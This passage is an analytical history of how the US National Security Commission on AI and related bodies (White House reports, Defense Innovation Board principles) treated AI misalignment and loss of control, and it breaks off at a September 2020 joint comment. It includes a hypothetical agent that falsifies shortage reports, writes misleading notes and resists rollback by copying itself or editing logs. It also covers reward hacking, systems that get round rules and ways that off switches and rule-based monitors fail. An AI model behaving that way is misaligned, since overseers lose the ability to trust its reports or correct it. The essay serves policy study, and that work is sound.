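# How Washington's AI security agenda of 2019–2021 left out loss of control, and how the idea came in later

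## The Commission and the terms used to describe AI risk

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary 15-member federal body that advised the US president and Congress on AI and national security from 2019 to 2021. Congress created it in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Its final report of March 2021 set out the main American agenda for AI and security, with recommendations on chip factories, immigration, weapons testing and the command of nuclear forces.

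A few years later, lawmakers in Washington and California were writing bills about a danger they called loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Judging whether the Commission's agenda left out this danger requires knowing how the Commission worked and what it meant by its terms, because people in defence and AI research often use the same words for different things.

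### Creation and mandate

Elise Stefanik, a Republican representative from New York, recalled at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in September 2020 that she had introduced a bill for a national security commission on AI on 20 March 2018 (*Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*, 2021). Her idea became part of the annual defence policy law, the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The American Institute of Physics described her as the key lawmaker behind the provision.

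Section 1051 of the act told the Commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defence. Congress also gave it nine subjects to review. Most of them, as listed in the *Preface* to the Commission's final report, concerned strength: competitiveness, technological advantage, research investment, the workforce and shared data. The list also included ethics, the potential risks of military use and the future evolution of AI.

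The main verb of the mandate was "advance", which helps explain why the Commission spent most of its effort on moving faster. The mandate is a weaker explanation for any omission of loss of control, because its last two subjects gave the Commission ample room to ask what might happen if AI systems became hard to control.

### Members and working method

The secretaries of defence and commerce and the senior members of six congressional committees chose the commissioners. Going by the list of employers that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) compiled as of December 2019, five of the 15 worked at large technology companies or had made their names there: Schmidt, Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for the intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie was a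 venture capitalist. Steve Chien, Ken Ford, William Mark, José-Marie Griffiths and Jason Matheny came from research institutes and universities. Work, Mignon Clyburn and Katharina McFarland had held senior government posts.

The full Commission first met on 11 March 2019 in Arlington, Virginia. By July, according to its draft *NSCAI Update to Congress* (2019), it had about 20 staff and had received more than 100 briefings, some of them classified. Four working groups met monthly on AI research, national security applications, the workforce, and international competition and cooperation. Three special projects on public-private partnerships, data, and responsible and ethical use spanned the groups' work. None of these seven titles included the word "safety". The subject fit most closely under the ethics project, which worked with a Pentagon advisory board that was drafting AI principles. The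 applications group was assigned autonomous weapons, according to May 2019 meeting papers that NSCAI released in 2020.

Reporters asked Work early on whether executives with a stake in government contracts should be advising Congress. He answered that members declared their companies' interests and that he and Schmidt wanted every recommendation to be "a consensus recommendation, preferably unanimous", so that no one person could tilt the result (C4ISRNET, *National security commission will offer big AI report in 2021*, 2019). When all 15 members must agree on a report, a worry that only two or three of them hold can drop out without anyone arguing against it. That may or may not have happened here.

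The Commission met in private for its first year. EPIC sued for access, and in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the Commission had to follow the law on open advisory committees as well as the Freedom of Information Act. The Commission then held five public plenaries, released more than 2,500 pages of records and posted over 700 pages of drafts for comment. Many briefings were classified, however, and officials removed text from the released copy of the July 2019 update. The papers record what the Commission published and agreed on, but a subject missing from them may still have been raised in a closed meeting.

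The commissioners unanimously approved the final report on 1 March 2021 and sent it to Congress and the president the same day, according to their announcement, which the technology news site Datanami carried as *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The government catalogue lists the report as Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), *Final Report*, at 756 pages. It has sixteen chapters in two parts, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition", followed by detailed action plans and appendices. Congress had extended the Commission's life by a year, and it closed in October 2021.

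### What the law counted as AI

In January 2019 the US government had no official definition of AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) pointed out. What it had was the working definition in the 2019 defence act, which Congress wrote out twice, once for the Pentagon in section 238 and once for the Commission. The Commission reprinted it in a footnote to NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, an opening chapter of the final report. Under its five parts, AI includes:

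1. any artificial system that carries out tasks in changing and unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or one that learns from experience and improves as it sees more data;
2. a system, in software, hardware or some other form, that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
3. a system built to think or act like a human, for example a neural network;
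4. a set of techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task;
5. a system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or a robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, deciding and acting.

Mark Dalton, a former Navy engineer now at the R Street think tank, complains in his 2026 entry on the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* that the Act's definition of AI is broad enough to include ordinary automation, and that Congress set no threshold for "significant human oversight". Both complaints are fair, but the breadth is useful for the question of control. The first part of the definition covers machines that act with little supervision, and it treats the lack of supervision as a mark of AI, not as a possible hazard. The fifth part covers agents that pursue goals. Dalton traces it to the textbook tradition of Stuart Russell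 and Peter Norvig, in which an intelligent machine is one that acts well towards its objectives. The definition does not specify whose objectives they are or what happens if they are the wrong ones. Because the statute included loosely supervised and goal-pursuing systems from the start, the Commission could not have set them aside as outside its subject.

### Four kinds of danger

An *accident* is harm from a system that fails to work as designed or meets conditions it was not built for. Suppose a target-recognition system is trained on summer photographs to tell missile launchers from trucks. In January it labels a fuel truck covered with a tarpaulin and snow as a launcher. Nobody intended the error, and the system is not pursuing a goal of its own. The remedy is to train it on winter photographs, test it in winter, and have an operator check its labels before anyone fires. If the operator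 turns the system off, it stays off. The Commission knew this kind of failure well. In the same opening chapter, it noted that machine-learning systems are opaque and fail to generalize when data in the field differ in character from the training data.

*Misuse* is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system. A terrorist group could put the same recognition software on a cheap drone and cause harm even if the software worked perfectly. Schmidt and Work focused mainly on misuse in their opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, where they wrote of "the malign uses of AI" and listed disinformation, cyber attacks, armed commercial drones and Chinese surveillance.

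Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers and users intend, and *misalignment* is the failure to do so. Suppose the Air Force puts a software agent in charge of spare parts and trains it to reduce the number of open shortage reports. That number is the agent's objective function, the quantity it is trained to maximise or minimise. Shipping parts lowers the number, but closing the reports without shipping the parts lowers it faster, so the agent does that at base after base and adds a plausible note to each report. It is competently pursuing a goal nobody intended. More skill would have helped the recognition system with the snowy truck, but it would make this agent worse, because its notes would be more convincing.

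An engineer then notices and tries to roll the agent back. A rollback would increase the number of open reports, so any plan to keep that number low has to prevent the rollback. A capable enough agent might copy itself to another server or edit the logs the engineer reads. The agent is misaligned even if she can shut it down, but the situation is *loss of control* only if nobody can.

The agent's failure and the recognition system's error with the truck can both be called malfunctions, but there are practical reasons to keep them apart. The International AI Safety Report, an expert survey that many governments support, lists both kinds of failure under "malfunctions" in its 2026 edition, though under separate headings, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A test can catch the truck error because the recognition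 system behaves the same way in the test as in the field, but an agent that edits logs may behave differently when tested. Being able to switch the system off is also a complete safeguard against the truck error, whereas an agent may resist being switched off.

Loss of control does not strictly require misalignment either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argue in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025) that what they call pure malfunctions could also cause it, even if the alignment problem were solved. In its briefing *AGI*, the evaluation group METR also counts cases where people passively give up oversight, without any system taking it from them.

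Definitions of loss of control differ on how bad things must get before the term applies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real case, in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit orders to change nothing. This counts as loss of control under the European wording but not under the report's, since people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues also reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but could estimate the economic damage for only 12. Those 12 ranged from blackouts to, in four cases, human extinction. They suggest grading events by how severe they are and how hard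 they are to stop, which seems more useful than a single threshold.

The term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, often appears in the same discussions. It was familiar in security circles long before the Commission. METR traces an early definition to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, which described systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The final report uses the phrase "more general AI". But AGI refers to a system's level of ability, whereas loss of control concerns the relation between a system and the people in charge of it. The spare-parts agent is not AGI, and a government can plan eagerly for AGI without considering whether anyone could switch it off.

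In these terms, the claim is that the Commission's agenda covered accidents and misuse but not misalignment or loss of control. Some initial evidence supports it. Schmidt's opening statement to the House Armed Services Committee hearing listed the "darker sides" of AI as biased systems, disinformation, weapons that fire without human intervention, authoritarian governments and terrorists. The chapter summaries on the contents page of NSCAI's *The Final Report* do not contain "misalignment" or "loss of control". But they do not contain "accident" either, even though the report has a whole chapter on making systems reliable. The summaries are therefore weak evidence, and the claim has to be checked against the chapters themselves.

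### Two meanings of "control"

Schmidt's remark about weapons can be misread because "human control" means different things in the military and in AI safety. Officers and military lawyers usually mean that a person, not a machine, decides to use force. DiNapoli (2026) follows this tradition in *The End of the Loop*, where he argues for "meaningful human control" of AI by the Department of Defense. One of his opening questions is whether automating lethal action is ever acceptable. In AI safety, the worry is whether a person's decision still affects the system. An officer could satisfy the lawyers by approving every strike while relying on a targeting agent that had learned to show her only the evidence that gets approvals.

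"Loss of control" is just as ambiguous. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, used it in the subtitle of *Technology Roulette* (2018), which he wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He predicted that the national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" through accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published three months after the Commission reported, lists "losing human control" alongside the acceleration of warfare as a risk of military competition. The Pentagon documents that Stix and colleagues collected use the phrase for an enemy seizing a nuclear or autonomous weapon, for stolen information and for near-misses in air combat.

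Some writers deliberately warned about AI accidents while dismissing loss of control. CNAS (2019), introducing a *Foreign Affairs* article that April, warned that a perceived race would push countries to deploy unsafe AI. A few lines later, it assured readers that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising".

Searching for the phrase "loss of control" alone therefore proves little. In a 2021 document it may refer to a severed radio link, and the idea may appear under other words. Most of the 130 works in the Apollo Research review never used the phrase. Passages that describe a system pursuing the wrong goal or resisting correction would count against the claim that the agenda left out loss of control, whatever the Commission called the problem. Finding them also requires searching for "unintended", "objective function" and "align".

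## Warnings about uncontrollable AI in Washington before 2019

When the Commission first met in March 2019, White House science advisers and parts of the defence establishment already knew of the worry that people might lose control of AI. Three of the 15 commissioners had touched on it in earlier work. Eric Horvitz had convened a panel of scientists who considered it. Andrew Moore had spoken at a White House workshop on AI safety and control. Jason Matheny, as director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' research arm, had used a checklist of hazards that Richard Danzig reprinted in *Technology Roulette*. Most of the scientists and officials who considered the worry decided that it could wait, though their reasons varied in quality.

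### The scientists' panel of 2008–2009

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The study drew on the mainstream of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. After several months of emails and calls, they met in late February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975.

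*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes a panel with three subgroups, one of them called "Pace, Concerns, Control". The panellists reviewed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves. They were sceptical of this and of "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They proposed that scientists tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turn attention to shorter-term problems. They also wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some members asked for a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could show how likely one was.

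The interim report contains little argument for the scepticism. Horvitz and Selman traced the worry to lay people, novelists and futurists, and they mentioned a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" without setting it out. They came closest to giving a reason when they wrote that the biologists of 1975 had faced urgent developments, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had felt "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

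The panel's other two subgroups worked on topics much closer to those the Commission later took up, including malware that learns, hostile governments, liability for autonomous systems and the targeting of weapons. Interest in the long-term question also continued. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that Stanford programme back to the panel but still described the long-term outcomes as "more speculative".

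### The White House workshops and report of 2016

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops on AI with universities and other partners, and asked for written comments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, reported that Oren Etzioni, who had sat on Horvitz's panel, opened the series by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with long-term concerns about general AI.

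The fourth workshop, held in Pittsburgh on 28 June, was about safety and control. One speaker was Dario Amodei, first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had just appeared, and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The paper's running example was an imaginary cleaning robot. That October, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reprinted the paper's list of problems. One of them is reward hacking, as when a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes disables its own vision, covers the messes up, or hides when people are around who could tell it about new ones. The spare-parts agent fails in the same way. So a White House report described a misaligned system in plain language almost two years before Congress created the Commission.

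The officials summed up the listed problems as a lack of common sense. They wrote that a system can be superhumanly good at mopping and still not know to keep a wet mop away from an electrical outlet. Lack of common sense explains the mop example but not the robot that hides, because hiding is a sensible way to get the reward and a smarter robot would be better at it.

At the Pittsburgh workshop, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at co-host Carnegie Mellon, proposed a remedy with a related gap. He argued that because AI algorithms are opaque, the most effective protection is to write a long list of possible bad outcomes and build specialised tests for them. The council's example was photo-captioning software that was accurate on a high percentage of photos but labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". Tests aimed at faces could have caught the error. But the method works only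 if somebody thinks of the bad outcome beforehand and the system behaves in the test as it will in use.

The council did set a demanding standard, writing that nobody should deploy a system without "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable. The Commission later adopted the phrase.

Some of the 161 public comments went further than the officials did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, published a selection of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI's Andrew Critch urged the builders of general AI to think like computer-security specialists, who search creatively for the ways a system might fail, because a powerful optimiser could find clever ways around its constraints. In the summer of 2016, Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked the White House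 for research on "interruptibility", meaning how to remove an algorithm's incentive to resist human interference when an interruption would reduce its future reward. The engineer meets this difficulty when she tries to roll back the spare-parts agent.

Others thought the worry was confused. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. Those fears don't depend on sentience, since Bostrom's algorithm needs only a reward to maximise. Stephen Smith, who replied for AAAI, had a better objection. He wrote that loss of control of AI was "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems", and he wanted a discipline of AI safety engineering that would learn from other fields. Much of safety engineering carries over to AI, and Smith's concern about systems that decide faster than people can monitor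 them was well founded. But unlike a faulty autopilot, a reward-maximising system may have an incentive to stop people from switching it off.

The council described an extreme case in which machines became too advanced for humans to understand, and people could be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". But it concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

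Part of the reason was that the council thought general AI was at least decades away, and the covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years. Yet the same report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with the letter's estimate, since 2040 was only 24 years away.

The conclusion rests more heavily on the claim that, in the near to medium term, the government should do "almost exactly the same" things whether or not the fears are justified. It should work on existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. The claim has considerable merit. Research on reward hacking or on verifying software helps with both a household robot and a superintelligence, and MIRI itself called the report "very promising". But the claim holds only while the same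 measures work against both accidents and misaligned agents, and the tests and off switches that are enough for accidents are not enough for a misaligned agent. An official who has read that a danger should have little impact on policy is also unlikely to ask when the two dangers will start to require different measures.

The council's safeguard was to watch for signs of general AI, which would work only if someone in government kept looking. It had asked researchers which milestones would show that general AI was getting close, and their suggestions included a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning and a single method that replaced several separate ones. President Obama also relied on advance warning when he told *Wired* that later generations would be able to see general AI coming "and figure it out".

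### The federal research plans of 2016 and 2019

Along with its report, the council issued the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, which set priorities for federally funded AI research. The plan's strategy on safety and security included long-term safety and "value alignment", the usual name for alignment at the time. The plan reached the Commission, whose files contain slides titled *A 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US* (2019) that reproduce the plan's cover and mention concern about the safety and transparency of AI.

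President Trump ordered agencies in February 2019 to give AI priority in their research budgets. In June, three months after the Commission began meeting, the council published an update, the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019). The update kept all seven strategies of 2016, including the one on safety and security, and added an eighth on partnerships with universities, industry and allies, according to EPIC's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019). Safety therefore stayed on the research agenda after the change of administration. This makes it likely that the language on value alignment survived too, though the update could have kept the strategy's heading and changed the text under it.

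If it did, the update is a narrow exception to the claim that Washington's 2019 agenda left out misalignment. The plan covered what agencies should study and contained no instructions for the people who buy, test or command military systems. It also came from the White House, whereas the claim about the Commission concerns a different body with a different audience.

### Danzig's *Technology Roulette*

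Danzig addressed that military audience directly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) launched his paper on 4 June 2018, ten weeks before Trump signed the law that created the Commission. According to CNAS, speakers at the launch included General James Cartwright, a former vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officials from IARPA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

Danzig accepted that the United States should seek military superiority through technology, but denied that superiority amounts to security. In the executive summary that CNAS published, he argued that a superior force deters attacks but not accidents, because nobody chooses to have an accident. Rivals also soon acquire whatever the United States invents, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety, which increases the number of complex systems that can interact badly. The closer the country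 comes to superiority, the greater the risk of losing control. Danzig thought that nobody could estimate this risk reliably, and he saw no way to eliminate it or even to keep it from growing.

The usual reassurance was that a person would stay "in the loop" and make the final decision. Danzig thought this had little and declining benefit, for reasons given in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), which is based on an interview with him. Modern commanders see the battle through screens, and a person who gets all their information from a machine cannot independently check it. An AI that defends networks might blame Russia for a North Korean attack on the electrical grid, and the president could then decide to retaliate against the wrong country. The article also cites a Patriot missile battery that shot down a British jet in 2003, killing both crew members.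 The battery's computer had classified the jet as hostile, and the operator did not override it in time.

Because Danzig expected failures, most of his remedies were about surviving them. He wanted the armed forces to give inadvertent disasters some of the effort they give enemy attacks, and to design systems that fail less harmfully and recover more easily. He argued that this had to happen at the design stage, because the insecurity of computer networks had shown how hard it is to regain control of a technology once everyone depends on it. He also wanted agreed reporting systems, common contingency plans and treaties with opponents, which he considered the most demanding part.

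The accidents, emergent effects and sabotage that Danzig predicted can all happen without a machine that pursues goals. *Breaking Defense* illustrates how failures compound one another with the mobilisation of 1914, when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France and his generals told him that changing the plan, which depended on railway timetables, would throw the army into chaos. Danzig could treat AI and synthetic biology together because the escape of an engineered pathogen from a laboratory doesn't require goals either. He recognised that AI was different in one respect, and pointed out that nuclear weapons cannot think, copy themselves or change their own controlling code. But he regarded a military AI that turns hostile as an extreme case, and simple error as far more likely.

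Danzig modelled his proposal for built-in off switches on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, whose makers had set it to shut down after a certain time. An expiry date works on a worm because the worm does nothing to prevent it, whereas a system that has to keep running to reach its goal would have a reason to delete the date. But Danzig's doubts about the human in the loop apply more strongly to such a system than to a faulty one, since a faulty system misleads the operator only by chance. The paper warned about loss of control but did not extend that warning to misalignment. A public comment to the Commission cited it in 2020.

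Matheny's checklist also leaves out whether a technology would do what its makers intended. It consists of six questions for IARPA to consider before it starts a programme, all about what other people might do or think. They cover how quickly a rival or a terrorist group could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret building it if it leaked, how foreign intelligence services might misread the work, whether defences could be developed first, how to make theft and copying harder, and which outside critics to trust on these questions.

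## The Pentagon's AI principles and the outside warnings to the Commission, 2019–2020

On 31 October 2019, four days before the Commission sent Congress its interim report, the Defense Innovation Board met at Georgetown University to vote on ethical principles for military AI. The Board, a panel of technologists that advises the secretary of defence, had been working with the Commission's ethics project, and Eric Schmidt chaired both bodies. The Board's members disagreed mainly about the principle on switching AI systems off, which is the nearest that Washington's AI security agenda of 2019–2020 came to loss of control.

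### The five principles

The Pentagon had asked for the principles in July 2018. Over the next 15 months the Board consulted more than 100 experts, reviewed almost 200 pages of public comments and ran a wargame that drew on classified information, according to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019). Members cut 25 draft principles to five. The secretary of defence could accept, change or reject them, and on 24 February 2020 he adopted all five with revised wording, published in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

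| Principle | The Board's text, October 2019 | Main changes in the Department's text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI | Adds "care"; drops "outcomes" |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | "Avoid" becomes "minimize"; drops the mention of harm |
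| Traceable | Technical experts understand the systems, with methods, data and design open to audit | "Technical experts" becomes "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | A well-defined domain of use, with tests of safety, security and robustness across the whole life cycle | "Robustness" becomes "effectiveness" |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and humans or automated means can disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour | "Harm or disruption" becomes "consequences"; drops "human or automated" |

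Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers and maintained that the new text kept "the spirit and intent" of the old one, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). In one case he thought the Department had gone further than the Board, since "relevant personnel" covers more people than "technical experts". The change from "robustness" to "effectiveness" is a small loss. A robust system keeps working when conditions change, but an effective one may not. The recognition system that mistook a snowy truck for a launcher, for example, could have been very effective in summer.

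The first four principles are sensible protections against accidents. They cover who is responsible for a system, whom it might treat unfairly, who understands it and how to test it. "Governable" applies later, when a system already in the field does something nobody intended.

### The argument about the off switch

The draft that Defense Innovation Board members brought to the meeting, reproduced in Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI*, called for AI systems that could detect unintended harm and "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that caused it. Read literally, this meant the AI would do the switching off. Danny Hillis, a computer designer who had joined by phone, wanted to add the word "human". The Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that members discussed the "off switch question" at length and that technical difficulties made the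 discussion harder. They settled on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" and approved the principles unanimously.

Hillis's reason was that AI systems he had built found "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them". He told the Board that some of this behaviour was "kind of self-preserving" and could drift out of step with what the designer intended. He called this one of the most dangerous potential aspects of such systems, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. Schmidt chaired the public meeting where Hillis gave this warning, 16 months before Schmidt's Commission finished its work, so at least one commissioner had heard the concern from a practitioner.

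Milo Medin, a Google vice president on the Board, told reporters that the switch could be ordinary software with fixed if-then rules that monitored the less predictable AI and shut it down, or a hardware cut-out that made certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compared this to the gear on early fighter planes that stopped the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way.

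Medin's design has the strength that it doesn't rely on the AI to report its own faults. But Hillis had just described systems that get around rules, and a rule-based monitor catches only what its author thought to forbid. If the Air Force had attached one to the spare-parts agent, the monitor would have allowed every false closure of a shortage report, because closing those reports was part of the agent's job. A physical barrier is much harder to get around, but it helps only with actions that can be physically blocked. Medin thought the hardest cases would arise in cyber operations, where engineers can't limit a system's reach as they can in the physical world.

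Schmidt spoke about control in a different sense, the military one. He said there was a line the military should not cross because doing so would violate "human control, human responsibility".

Four months later the Department removed the words that Hillis had won. Navy Times noted that the change could be contentious. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reported that Shanahan still insisted "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system. The off switch therefore remained, but the adopted text doesn't require that a person be able to use it. That matters little for a faulty system, which an automatic cut-out may well stop faster than an operator could, but it matters more if the system has the wrong goal and the cut-out is part of it.

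### What an off switch takes for granted

The principle applies to deployed systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". It is effective only if somebody notices the behaviour and the switch works. The recognition system meets both conditions.

Neither condition is safe to assume for the spare-parts agent. Its closed reports look like good work until someone counts the parts in a warehouse. Even then, a capable enough agent may resist a rollback. The "governable" principle calls for engineers to provide an off switch, but not to build a system that won't interfere with it or to test whether the system would.

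In 2019 this assumption was reasonable for most of what the Pentagon wanted from AI, such as maintenance forecasts, personnel management and intelligence analysis. A program that predicts when an engine will fail has no way to resist human control. But the Board also meant its principles to cover later systems. Michael McQuade, the member who led the project, wanted them to be "not just for today", though he would not call them timeless.

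### The Board's longer document

The principles take up half a page. The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* gives the reasoning behind them and draws much more on AI safety research. It cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the source of the White House's cleaning robot example, and the talk Eric Horvitz gave at the Pittsburgh workshop in 2016.

In its section on reliability, the Board tells testers to watch for "sub-optimal behaviors", including "mis-specifying a goal or value-function". The spare-parts agent failed because its goal was mis-specified. The Board proposed specific and objective metrics as the remedy. Good metrics expose many bad goals, but the agent's goal was itself such a metric, the number of open reports, and the agent did extremely well on it.

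On governability, the Board recommended designs that permit "safe interruptibility" where appropriate, a property Nick Bostrom had asked the White House to study in 2016. An agent that learns by trial and error also learns from interruptions, so a robot that operators keep stopping may take a route where they can't reach it. The Board cited work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that some learning agents can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions, and it noted later extensions to several agents in changing environments. It warned that interrupting a system without spoiling its learning is "no easy task". Although the Board knew of this research, it didn't include safe interruptibility in the principle itself.

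The Board explained why in a footnote. It had considered whether the Department should require the ability to disable its AI systems completely, but decided against this because the military already uses ordinary systems that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". The Board then conceded that worries about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable". The comparison with existing weapons is weaker than it looks, because a missile in flight is beyond recall for only minutes and can't learn or copy itself in that time.

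The Board also had a broader reason for confidence. It argued that unintended consequences are familiar in every branch of engineering, and it pointed to the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had travelled more than 162 million miles without a reactor accident. That record shows that the military can run dangerous machines carefully for decades. It is much weaker evidence about systems that learn, because they, unlike reactors, may behave differently during an inspection or find ways around safety rules.

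The Board's recommendations were more general than its analysis. The 12 recommendations included a university research programme on "AI safety, security, and robustness", an annual conference under the same title, and better benchmarks and testing. The recommendations chapter does not contain the words "interrupt" or "disobey". General AI is missing altogether, and the five chapters and the glossary contain neither "general intelligence" nor "superintelligence". "Loss of control" appears only in a footnote, in the title of Richard Danzig's paper. Yet the Board wrote that the speed and direction of AI progress were highly uncertain, and that nobody could be clear about what the field would look like even a decade later. That uncertainty is a reason to plan for more capable systems as well as existing ones.

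### The intelligence agencies' version

The U.S. intelligence agencies issued their own AI principles on 23 July 2020, according to *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The six headings in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* cover respect for the law, transparency, objectivity, human-centred use, security and resilience, and sound science. None corresponds to the Pentagon's "governable" principle.

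The nearest equivalent is the last question in a companion guide, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020). The question is whether the people who receive a complaint about an AI tool have authority to "modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI". The guide has no question about whether an official with that authority would be able to stop the AI. Neither the guide nor the document it accompanies contains the words "disengage" or "deactivate".

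The guide notes that an AI can produce the expected result "despite using inappropriate criteria", and it recommends explainable methods so that analysts can detect this. Such methods would also help with a misaligned system, provided the explanations are accurate. But the guide requires tests only for "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", and in 2020 few officials would have counted a system that resists human control among them.

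### The Commission's interim report

Schmidt's other panel, NSCAI, delivered its *Interim Report* on 4 November 2019. The report's five lines of effort were research, national security applications, talent, the protection of American technological advantages, and global cooperation. It also set out seven guiding principles. The first held that global leadership in AI is a national security priority, and the second that the country urgently needs to adopt AI for defence. The others called for a shared sense of responsibility between companies and government, for training Americans and attracting foreign talent, and for keeping research and enterprise free while guarding against foreign threats. They also called for treating ethics and strategic necessity as compatible, and for an American approach to AI grounded in the rule of law.

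Most of the dangers the report described came from other people. The commissioners worried that the United States would lose its place as the leading innovator, and that rival states and non-state groups would use AI to attack infrastructure, spread disinformation and wage war. They also cited China's use of AI for repression. Apart from the worry about falling behind, these are cases of misuse in the sense used here.

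The Commission recognised a tension between fielding AI quickly and making sure that it works safely, but resolved it in favour of speed, writing that "we must not allow technical hurdles to serve as excuses for inaction". It even saw an "ethical imperative to accelerate the fielding of safe, reliable, and secure AI systems", because more discriminating weapons could spare civilians and protect soldiers. This argument has some merit, since more people would die if a tested targeting aid that prevents deaths were delayed. But it depends on the systems being safe and on tests that can establish whether they are. The Board's own document said that established testing methods were insufficient for some kinds of machine learning.

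In March 2020 NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* restated the seven principles and described a commission determined to speed up American efforts "to win the AI competition". In a more reflective memo that July, NSCAI (2020) wrote that it was trying to separate hype from reality and to build ethical guidelines "while many of the implications remain hypothetical, not yet real". Sorting dangers in this way puts Chinese surveillance, which already existed, ahead of machines that resist correction.

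### The joint comment of September 2020

The Commission invited public comments in May 2020, and on 30 September three organisations that worked on the most extreme risks of AI replied together. They were the outsiders most likely to raise misalignment with the Commission. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a think tank that studies threats to civilisation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had followed the White House workshops of 2016. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, founded by Stuart Russell, does technical research on making AI systems "provably beneficial".

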